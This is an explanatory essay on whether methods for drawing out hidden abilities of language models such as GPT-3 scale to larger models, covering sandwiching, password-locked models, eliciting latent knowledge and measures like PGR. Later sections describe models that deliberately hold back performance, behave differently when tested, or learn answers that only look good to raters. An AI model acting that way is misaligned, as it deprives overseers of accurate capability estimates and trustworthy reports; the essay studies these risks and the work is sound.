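# Do methods for drawing out GPT-3's hidden abilities scale to larger models?

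## What was asked about GPT-3, and what would it mean for a method to scale?

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model (a program that continues a piece of text). It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. People who experimented with it came to suspect that it contained more knowledge than its answers to plain questions showed. By 2021 some AI safety researchers were asking how to get that knowledge out, and whether the methods that worked on GPT-3 would still work on models ten or a hundred times its size. Such methods are usually called *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one. A *latent capability* is an ability that appears with the right prompt or a little extra training, but not by default.

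GPT-3 acquired its abilities by training on one task, predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a training run of 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a second collection of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English-language Wikipedia. A model at this stage, before any training to follow instructions, is called a *base model*. The training rewards accurate prediction whether the text is a cardiology textbook or a forum thread recommending home remedies. A model that predicts both well must have learned something from both, and the wording of the prompt determines which kind of text it continues.

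One test in the GPT-3 paper gives a small example of how this can conceal an ability. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing indicates that the next word must be the last, so the model also gives weight to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example, and 86.4% with several.

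### Prompting, fine-tuning and human feedback

Prompting changes only the text given to the model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as formulating the input to get a model to perform a desired task. The prompt may contain just an instruction ("zero-shot") or an instruction with worked examples ("few-shot"). GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples.

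Adding examples to a prompt can have a large effect. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, Brown and colleagues report 14.4% correct with an instruction alone, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with several. The model's parameters did not change, and examples drawn from other questions could hardly have supplied the missing facts, so most of the additional correct answers must have relied on information already in the model. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of answer expected, were unlike GPT-3's training data. They leave open whether examples in a prompt teach a model a task on the spot or help it recognise one from its training, and strictly speaking only the second would be elicitation.

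Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, each with its correct output. It usually gives the best scores, but someone has to produce the correct outputs, and with enough examples it can teach the model things it did not know before.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks such as summarising, where people can recognise a good answer more easily than define one. People compare the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training then teaches the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Because human judges set the standard, the method becomes awkward once a model could give better answers than they can judge.

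### The health-advice example

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a programme of work on that case in 2021. Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3's training data included a great deal of writing about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would. But when asked for advice, it played what she called "a strange improv game", continuing the prompt as a random internet user might. She asked how people could get GPT-3 to give the best health advice it can if they understand less about illness, in some sense, than it does. She also asked how they could tell whether it was giving its best advice.

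Checking the results is difficult because the obvious judge, the person giving the feedback, is assumed to know less than the model. One commenter on the proposal warned that if human ratings both train the model and measure the result, the model will probably learn to give advice that looks good to the raters. He wanted experts kept out of the training entirely, and Cotra agreed that this should be a major goal. In her practical plan, which she called sandwiching, researchers have non-experts train the model and then compare the result with what experts could have achieved.

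The example assumes that GPT-3 had usable medical knowledge, and the evidence for that is mixed. Nabla, a health-technology company, tried the model on medical tasks, although OpenAI's guidelines listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. *GPT-3 Is No MD*, a summary of that trial, reports that GPT-3 fell short on most of the questions. The model did better in a later experiment by Harvard researchers, which used 48 short descriptions of patients. MDLinx's *Are your patients diagnosing themselves with AI?* reports that GPT-3 included the right diagnosis in a list of three in 88% of cases, compared with 54% for lay people and 96% for physicians. On triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, it did about as well as lay people and much worse than physicians.

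So the guess holds up for naming an illness but fails for deciding what to do next, which is a large part of what a sick person wants to know. Tidy written cases are also easier than a conversation with a patient. By the time of the Harvard experiment, OpenAI offered versions of GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions, so the figures are weaker evidence about the base model Cotra had in mind.

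### The requirement about size

Cotra wanted methods that would work beyond GPT-3. She asked researchers to argue, or show by experiment, that people would not have to do much more oversight work if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each instance of the task took 10 or 100 times longer to demonstrate or evaluate. She also asked that the method not depend on the researchers' own understanding of the subject, since that would not carry over to other subjects. Building a larger model did not count as a solution, because the aim was to draw out the abilities the existing model already had. She thought companies had little incentive to meet these conditions, because a business can choose easy tasks, hire the best available judges and write special rules for its own field.

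Cotra excluded AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a case study, even though it makes moves that top players might not recognise as good. A computer can work out who won without human judgement, and that signal goes on drawing out better play however large the model becomes. Health advice has no such signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, objected to her first wording. He argued that even if training rewards winning and scores it perfectly, a very capable system could still develop aims of its own while learning to win. Cotra accepted this and added a qualification, which doesn't affect her contrast between Go and health advice.

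### The exchange with MIRI

Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both of MIRI, commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected, but he wanted the proposal to state the problem without a preferred solution because, he said, 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well. In his version of the problem, GPT-3 obviously contains a lot of medical knowledge, and the task is to find a way to make it use that knowledge that "scales better than prompt engineering using a lot of human labor". Users of the method should also not have to worry that the model will imitate an internet troll on a given day.

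He preferred to look inside the model. Training on human feedback treats the model as a black box; nobody knows where in the parameters its medical knowledge sits, or how to make it apply that knowledge instead of some other pattern. Hubinger agreed that making the workings of language models transparent was the most valuable direction in ordinary machine-learning research. Cotra was interested too, but she doubted that tools modelled on neuroscience would scale to a model whose concepts people do not share. Her objection is fair, and it means that interpretability has to be tested for whether it scales, just as prompting and feedback do. Someone who can identify "pneumonia" inside a model because he knows what pneumonia is may not be able to identify a category no physician has ever used.

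Hubinger mainly objected to the choice of task. He wanted researchers to work directly on getting models to tell people everything they know, and feared that anyone trying to build a good medical adviser would spend most of their time on engineering specific to medicine. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check on whether the problem was hard enough, and that nobody needed to build a product. She also thought a call for "honest" models would attract work on errors people can already spot, whereas the interesting cases are those where the model could add to what its judges know. Some of her cases, such as having people who can't program supervise a model that writes code, have little to do with honesty. Hubinger partly accepted this, but still expected a lot of wasted product engineering.

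Cotra and Yudkowsky differed more sharply over how far a success could be extrapolated. Cotra's working assumption was that techniques that let less capable people match the judgements of more capable ones had a good chance of still working once the model had passed the best humans. Yudkowsky replied that success in such an experiment might depend on unstated conditions. The model may have been too weak to form a detailed picture of the psychology of the people judging it, the training may have applied only a little optimisation, and the test may have closely resembled the training. A much more capable system could break all of these conditions at once, and he wanted authors to state them. Neither had data on the point in 2021.

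### Whether there is anything to extract

All of this assumes that GPT-3 has the knowledge in a form that a method could reach. Another commenter on Cotra's proposal described two extremes. At one, GPT-3 has a working model of true medicine and a model of the mistakes that various kinds of people make, and it gives poor advice because poor advice is a likely continuation of the text. A method would then only need to remove the mistakes. At the other extreme, GPT-3 has a stock of plausible medical statements and nothing inside it that distinguishes the good from the bad, so there is nothing to extract. Training could still produce a good adviser, but only because the trainers supplied the truth, and the commenter called the project "basically doomed" in that case. He placed GPT-3 at some unknown point between the two.

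A third participant thought the model's knowledge might be patchy. The model might be skilled at some narrow problems, such as estimating a drug's side effects from what people write about it online, but have little ability to combine one field with another. The Harvard figures, good on diagnosis and poor on triage, would fit this view, though 48 cases are too few to establish it.

Because of this dispute, anyone judging a method has to ask how much correct information it gave the model. If a few examples about unrelated illnesses make a model's advice on asthma much better, the knowledge of asthma was probably already in the model. But if the improvement takes ten thousand answers written by doctors, we can't tell from the experiment whether the method elicited that knowledge or taught it.

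### Three meanings of "scale"

When researchers report that a method scales, they may mean only that it still raises scores on a larger model. They may also mean that it recovers the same share of the available ability, or that it does so for about the same human effort. A method can meet one of these standards and fail another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test by default and 60 at its *ceiling*, the best score it could reach, which researchers usually estimate by fine-tuning it on correct answers. A prompt that raises the score to 55 recovers three quarters of the difference. On a larger model, with a default score of 60 and a ceiling of 90, the same prompt gives 70. It still adds 10 points, but it recovers only a third of the difference and leaves 20 points unused, up from 5. A team might get the share back up to three quarters by employing specialists for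 six months, but that is far more effort than the smaller model required if volunteers had needed only an afternoon.

Cotra's requirement is mainly about human effort, but she also wants the best advice the model can give, so the share of the model's ability that a method draws out matters too. A method scales in the full sense if it maintains that share in larger models without requiring much more human work.

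By this standard, the GPT-3 paper shows less than its rising curves suggest. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them all with few-shot prompts. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew. A worked example takes no more work to write for a large model than for a small one, so the labour stayed the same. But they did not fine-tune GPT-3, so they had no ceiling from which to calculate a share. The best closed-book result they give for comparison on WebQuestions, 44.7%, comes from a fine-tuned model in a different family. A method's effect can also reverse with size. Fill-in-the-blank examples helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA but lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%.

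Those eight models made a good experiment because they shared their training text and differed mainly in size. A *successor*, the next model that a company releases, usually differs in several ways at once. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) observes that GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from few or no examples was mostly absent in GPT-2, a model over 100 times smaller, and attributes the change to scale. But the training text had grown from 40 to 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). OpenAI had also filtered GPT-2's text to leave only English, and let more of other languages into GPT-3's. If a prompt for translating French fails on GPT-2 and succeeds on GPT-3, the cause may be the model's greater size or the additional French in its training text.

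## How can one measure an ability that a model has but does not show?

A model that correctly answers a large set of new, hard questions has the ability to answer such questions, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given a poor prompt. A test score is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do. GPT-3's score on WebQuestions almost tripled when the prompt included several examples, and even the higher score may not be its limit.

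*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would make it exhibit the capability, meaning a prompt that does not itself provide the ability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt. It is narrower than the usual sense of latent capability because it excludes abilities that appear only after a little training.

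*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a measured limit can depend on the method. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. When they amplified the most active neurons (internal units of the network) by fixed amounts, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%. When they trained a small add-on network to choose the amounts for each question, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 38.4%. Neither method changed the model's own parameters. A team that had tried only the fixed amounts might have concluded that the model had little hidden ability.

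Some of the seven-point gain on MMLU-Pro may have been adaptation to that test rather than hidden knowledge, because the add-on network had trained on correct answers to 70% of the test's questions. When Pan and colleagues applied the network to other tests without retraining, Qwen2.5-3B gained 0.1 points on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and lost 2.3 on school mathematics problems.

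People who assess models for dangerous abilities need an estimate of the most a model could do, not just a lower bound. *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* notes that current evaluations rely on nobody finding a method much better than the evaluators' own, and argues that this is doubtful because the format of the fine-tuning data can change the result. For example, a model may learn to choose chess moves better or worse depending on whether it sees the game in standard notation or as a conversation in which two players exchange moves. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* answers this partly by comparing labour and skills. If the evaluators are as skilled as the people who will later use the model, and work as hard at it, their best score is a reasonable estimate of the most those people will get, though someone with a better method could still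 exceed it.

### The elicitation gap and the share recovered

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score under a given method and its ceiling. Researchers also calculate the share of the available improvement that a method recovers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this share the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small model labels examples and a larger model trains on those labels. The small model is a *weak supervisor*, a person or model that provides training labels for a more capable model, and it plays the part of a human who knows less than the system in training. The formula is:

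PGR = (score with the method − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means that the larger model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches its ceiling. Suppose researchers apply the same method, with the same supervisor, to a model and then to its successor:

| | Weak supervisor | Score with the method | Ceiling | PGR | Elicitation gap |
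|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10 |
| Successor | 60 | 72 | 90 | 12/30 = 0.4 | 18 |

Accuracy rose by two points, but the share recovered fell from a half to two fifths.

PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 62, a one-point error in the measured score changes the PGR by 0.5. PGR also depends on which score the gap is measured from. Prompting has no weak supervisor, so researchers who want to calculate the share of the gap it recovers usually start from the model's default score. The result is not comparable with a PGR measured from a supervisor's score, even on the same test.

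### Where the ceiling comes from

Burns and colleagues estimate the larger model's ceiling in the usual way, by fine-tuning it on correct labels. They describe the result, intuitively, as "everything the strong model knows". Training on correct answers shows the model what the task is and rewards it for accuracy, so any remaining errors presumably come from things it doesn't know.

Fine-tuning can overestimate a model's hidden ability because it can also teach the model new abilities. In the post *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a method that needs no human labels was trained on about 2,000 examples and recovered 91–99% of the gap between the model without fine-tuning and a model fine-tuned on correct labels. The result did not hold with about 30,000 examples, because scores rose faster with correct labels than with the unsupervised method. The post's explanation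 is that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. If so, part of the apparent shortfall was knowledge that the model had never had, and no elicitation method could have recovered it.

This complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. If a team fine-tunes a small model on 2,000 examples and its successor on 30,000, more of the successor's ceiling will reflect what fine-tuning taught it, and the PGR of any other method will fall for that reason alone. Using the same examples for both models removes the most obvious source of error, but the larger model may still learn more from each example.

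For some tasks, researchers cannot measure a ceiling. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that correct labels will not be available for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. In Cotra's health example, physicians could write correct answers about illnesses they understand, and a team could fine-tune the model on those answers. But if the model contained information about an illness that no physician had, nobody could write the labels, and researchers could calculate neither the elicitation gap nor the PGR. Sometimes researchers learn the answer later, when a treatment works or a forecast comes true. Otherwise they have to extrapolate from tasks they can check.

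Burns and colleagues give a reason to think this extrapolation is too optimistic. Training text already contains examples of people solving the checkable tasks as well as people can. Knowledge that people lack would not appear there as directly. A model would have had to work it out for itself, and it might be harder to draw out.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

A model's default score doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it, because the score can be the same whether the ability is latent or missing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring, in bits, how much information the model absorbs in training. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions take fewer bits. An answer with probability one half takes 1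 bit, and one with probability 0.87 takes about 0.2 bits.

To calculate the *excess description length* (EDL), researchers train the model on a sequence of examples. Before it learns from each one, they record how many bits the correct answer costs it. They add up these costs. After training, they measure the average cost of an answer on new examples, multiply it by the number of training examples, and subtract the result:

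EDL = (total cost of the n training answers, each measured before the model learns from it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, at 1 bit per answer, and finish at 0.2 bits. The first model reaches its final level after five examples. Encoding its training answers takes 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.2 = 24 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits leaves an EDL of 4 bits. The second model improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its answers take about 0.6 bits on average, or 60 in total, and its EDL is 40 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed ten times as much information. The first model probably had most of the ability already.

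A single example can have a large effect when the model is unsure only of what the user wants. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can do the sum needs one example to learn which kind of answer to give. Teaching takes longer when a task depends on many separate pieces of knowledge. If a task requires 50 unrelated facts and each training example contains one of them at random, it takes about 225 examples on average for every fact to appear. In Donoway and colleagues' mathematical model of this case, each example contributes more than the last until most of the facts are covered, and they treat that rise as a sign of teaching.

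The EDL doesn't count pure memorisation. If the labels are random, memorising them doesn't help with new examples, so the EDL is about zero. But it depends on the training procedure, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both are trained in the same way. It can also include what a model learns about the format of the answer, such as writing "The answer is 7" instead of "7", so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part that contains the answer. A small EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, since a new rule may be short. For example, a model could learn to convert Celsius into an invented temperature scale from very few bits, even if it had never seen the scale before.

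*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the measure on models of several families and sizes, using tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a comparable score, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to achieve much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. These results are better evidence than the earlier calculations, which were deliberately simplified.

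An earlier paper led by Donoway, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), counts trained parameters instead of bits. The method is to fine-tune a few randomly chosen parameters, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much this closes the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows. If each parameter is 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text. That is far too little to contain a school subject, so most of what the fine-tuned model knew must have come from the unchanged parameters.

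The pattern held across model sizes and families, including reasoning models, which receive further training to write out long chains of intermediate steps. This suggests that abilities do not become more deeply buried as models grow, so elicitation may keep working on larger ones. However, "up to 50%" is the best case, and the experiments relied on fine-tuning. Even if changing only a hundred numbers would bring out an ability, knowing this doesn't help people find the right values when they have no correct answers to train on.

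Smaller experiments also support this. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes adapting bert-tiny, a very small pretrained language model, to judge whether a film review is positive. Training began to succeed with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, around half a percent of those available, while two small networks trained from scratch on other tasks needed 14–32%. The paper warns that the comparison is not controlled and that results from one tiny model on one task are weak evidence about large models. In the toy counting tasks of *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning took longer when the model had no closely related ability to build on, and longer still when the training examples contained a misleading pattern. Slow learning may therefore be due to misleading examples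 rather than a missing ability.

### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

Researchers can know the ceiling if they hide the ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They took the score with the password as the ceiling, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Most of the experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

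Fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations was the most effective method. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Scores came close to the ceiling on every task except explaining errors in code. The models had developed that hidden skill through reinforcement learning, and training them to imitate written explanations did not recover all of it. Researchers running an ordinary experiment, with no password to reveal the true ceiling, would have taken the fine-tuned score as the best the model could do. A ceiling estimated by fine-tuning can therefore be too low as well as too high.

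The demonstrations also unlocked skills they did not cover. Training on demonstrations from one category of mathematics problem unlocked the other categories. When a model had hidden skills in both code and mathematics, demonstrations in one field helped to unlock the other, even when each field had its own password. But demonstrations from a field where the model had no hidden skills had little effect.

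Greenblatt and colleagues got weaker results when the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a less capable model. The locked models did better than Llama-7B itself but often stayed far below their ceilings, and adding more demonstrations did not help. The trainers in Cotra's health example would also be less capable than the model they were training.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested what happens when nobody can demonstrate a good answer but a computer can identify one. In one procedure, they had the model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This kind of reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors. It can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, and it did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and rarely produced a correct solution.

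*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with models whose hidden ability had been made harder to recover by circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models, so a test that used prompting alone would have wrongly found them unable to write the code.

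An ability hidden behind a password may still be easier to draw out than one that a model naturally fails to show. A password works as a simple switch, whereas whether GPT-3 gives good or bad advice may depend on the prompt in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that, on most of the tasks, they had trained the strong behaviour directly before hiding it, so it may have been easier to recover than a natural ability would be. If GPT-3 had medical knowledge, nobody had trained it to turn that knowledge into advice. In *Stress testing capability elicitation*, a post about the same work, the researchers say their main target is models that give poor answers on purpose, and they claim only "some relevance" to other models that could do better.

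The researchers worried that fine-tuning might hide an ability only superficially, so they built small models of 18 million parameters and trained some of them with the lock from the beginning. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had acquired the lock later, though the total was still small. The experiments do not show whether the amount of data needed grows with model size, because the larger models were all roughly the same size.

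### Improvement measured in training compute

Another way to compare methods is by how much more training compute would produce the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the *compute-equivalent gain*. For example, if a prompt raises a model's score from 50 to 60, and a model trained with five times as much compute scores 60 without the prompt, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is five. Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results and estimated that most of the techniques they examined had gains of more than five, and some more than twenty.

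These 2023 figures cover more than elicitation, because the survey included tools such as web browsers, which let a model look up facts it never learned. The measure needs no ceiling and puts results from different tests on one scale. But it requires a good estimate of how scores rise with compute, and that relation can change as models grow. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, a prompt that adds 5 points is equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points for larger models, the same 5-point improvement is equivalent to a tenfold increase. The compute-equivalent gain more than triples, even though the prompt adds the same number of points.

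## What reasons are there to expect methods to keep working on larger models, or to stop?

Researchers can't test a method on a larger model that nobody has built yet, so to predict how well it will work there, they need a reason to think that results from existing models will or won't carry over. Many of the reasons proposed so far concern *alignment*, getting an AI system to do what people want, in systems far more capable than GPT-3. They also apply to drawing out hidden abilities, because a model that could give good medical advice but gives bad advice isn't doing what the patient wants.

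### Methods that depend on a model's weakness

A method may work only because the model still lacks some ability. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks whether a proposed AI system would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if its abilities changed. In one of his examples, developers reward a system for one thing and add restrictions so that the best way to earn the reward also produces a side effect they want. A more capable system finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. Trainers of a medical model might reward answers that cover every item on a checklist, assuming that the model can do this only by working out the patient's illness. A larger model might learn to cover the checklist without working out the illness.

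If a method relies on the model being unable to do something, and a larger model will be able to do it, the method will fail at some size, and results on smaller models may not show this in advance. Not every method relies on such a weakness. Putting worked examples in a prompt, for instance, does not obviously do so. Garrabrant suggests imagining that the system has fully maximised whatever it is optimising. In RLHF, the answer with the highest possible score may be one that exploits the scoring model's mistakes.

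The relative strength of a system's parts also matters. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems, and only the first improves, it may start to find plans that exploit the second part's blind spots. One commenter doubted that this was a general problem, since developers often train both parts the same way, which should make them similarly capable. But human judges do not improve along with the model.

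Garrabrant also describes the opposite case, in which a method fails on weak systems but works on strong ones. A system that acts on its predictions of what people would approve of may be safe if those predictions are accurate, but errors can multiply if it bases many predictions on earlier ones. So a method that fails on a small model may still work on a large one.

To test the main argument, researchers could enlarge the model that writes the answers, keep the scoring model fixed, and ask experts who took no part in the training to grade the results. If the method depends on the answering model being weak, the scoring model's scores will keep rising while the experts' grades level off or fall (reward over-optimisation). If both keep rising, the method avoids this problem at the sizes tested.

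### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a different reason for doubt, which does not require the model to outwit anyone during training. In the report's example, an AI system operates the machinery of a building that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, receives the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many series of actions for one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

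Some of these series are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a robber tamper with the camera and take the diamond, and the predicted footage would still show the diamond in its place. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage without representing the tampering in some form, and people need a way to get that information out of the model.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

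The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions, and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. When a robber has tampered with the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

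The argument runs as follows:

1. People can label only the cases they understand.
2. In those cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
3. Training takes account only of the answers.
4. Therefore, good results in training do not show which of the two reporters people have obtained.

The human simulator even has an advantage if people sometimes label cases wrongly, because it reproduces their mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same reasoning to language models. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not favor telling the truth over telling the questioner what he thinks is true, as long as he is right about every training question. A medical model trained this way could do very well on illnesses that doctors understand but repeat the textbook's mistakes on others.

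Christiano and colleagues consider whether better training data would help. The person operating the building could label the footage herself, since she knows which tricks she has used. Suppose that the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while an onlooker checks for three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the onlooker will now make mistakes in training, but one that imitates a person thorough enough to check all hundred flaws will not. That reporter fails only later, when the system exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, but teaching them everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

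If the data can't separate the two reporters, researchers could add a penalty that makes the human simulator less likely to emerge. Model size matters most for this approach. A human simulator must model how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts, so a penalty for complexity should favour the direct translator when the predictor is small. But the human simulator's complexity depends only on people, while the direct translator's may increase with the size of the predictor, with no obvious upper limit. Suppose, for example, that simulating a person has a complexity of 100 units for any predictor, and that translation has a complexity of 20 units for a small predictor and 200 for one ten times as large. The same penalty would then favour the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one.

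Penalising computation time may work better. The predictor has already worked out what will happen, and a direct translator can reuse that work, while a human simulator has to reason through the footage again. This advantage might grow with model size, but it exists only if the training questions are so hard that simulating a person takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build such a dataset. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describes another idea, which uses pairs of situations with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so researchers could reward reporters whose answers differ.

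All this shows that training could produce the wrong reporter, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They do so because they fear that methods that rely on people keeping up with AI will fail soon after AI overtakes people, leaving too little time to invent new methods.

An experiment could show which kind of reporter tends to result from training. Researchers would train a model with labels from novices, then ask it about cases where the novices are wrong and the researchers know the truth. A human simulator would repeat the novices' errors. Running the test on models of several sizes would show whether the errors become more common as models grow. The same test would work for methods that look for the truth inside a model without using labels.

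### Answers that only look good

The commenter who wanted experts kept out of Cotra's training experiments based his warning on a more general argument that training improves whatever people measure, and that people who know less than the model can reliably measure only how good its answers seem. They may not even know which questions to ask. Someone who asks for a fusion power plant design, for example, might not think to ask whether it could also serve as a bomb.

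He thought people already had long experience of this problem. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract but not the law, and her lawyer knows the law but not exactly what she wants. Together they usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal expertise would. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. He gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a solution to Cotra's version of the problem that worked across subjects without a major conceptual advance. He also expected projects that relied entirely on human ratings to produce the most impressive demonstrations.

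Cotra replied that people had put little effort into the problem and that nobody knew how hard it was. Another participant suggested that the business owner might do as well as the expert if she studied the relevant law for a year. A year is too long to spend on one contract, but AI assistance might provide the equivalent of that study.

The comparison with lawyers shows that clients lose something when they rely on an expert they can't judge, but it doesn't show that they lose more as the expert gets better. A client may still do better with an excellent lawyer than with a mediocre one. People can also judge some results without expertise, as when a patient who can't diagnose a rash sees that it has gone. If the argument is right, methods should fail mainly where results are slow to appear or invisible. Researchers could test this in those cases by comparing non-experts' ratings with experts'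 marks. The warning would be correct if larger models raised the ratings more than the marks.

### Models that behave differently under test

Researchers learn whether a method works by testing it. If a model can recognise tests and behaves differently during them, a good result shows only how the model behaves under test. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2022 list of dangers, arguing that a system which understands its own situation can choose what people see, including how capable it appears. He also expected some problems to appear only in highly capable systems, or to return in them after developers had apparently fixed them in weaker ones. If so, a method could pass every test on small models and fail on a larger one.

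Such behaviour would distort the measures of elicitation. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60, the method scores 70, and the model's ceiling seems to be 80. The PGR is then 0.5. But if the model holds back during the fine-tuning that researchers use to find the ceiling, and could score 90, the true PGR is only about 0.33. A model might also give its best advice only when someone is checking.

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models that perform at two very different levels. These prove that one model can do so, but not that ordinary training would have this effect. A direct test is to give a model the same requests with and without signs that it is being tested. A difference in performance that increased with model size would support the argument. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against it, since the model might be responding to signs of testing that the researchers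 had left in both versions.

### Findings that survived earlier changes

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that findings about neural networks often hold even after abrupt changes in what the networks can do. He noted that several important findings had already done so, and reasoned that the older and newer networks must share some mechanism that explains this. He concluded that other findings will probably hold too, provided that people think carefully about which generalisation to draw.

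Steinhardt's first case is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Networks later gained from pretraining on large datasets and then learned to pick up tasks from a few examples, but every network he knew of still had the weakness. Training on such inputs also remained the main remedy, though it has only ever been a partial one. In this case, both the problem and the method for addressing it persisted as networks advanced.

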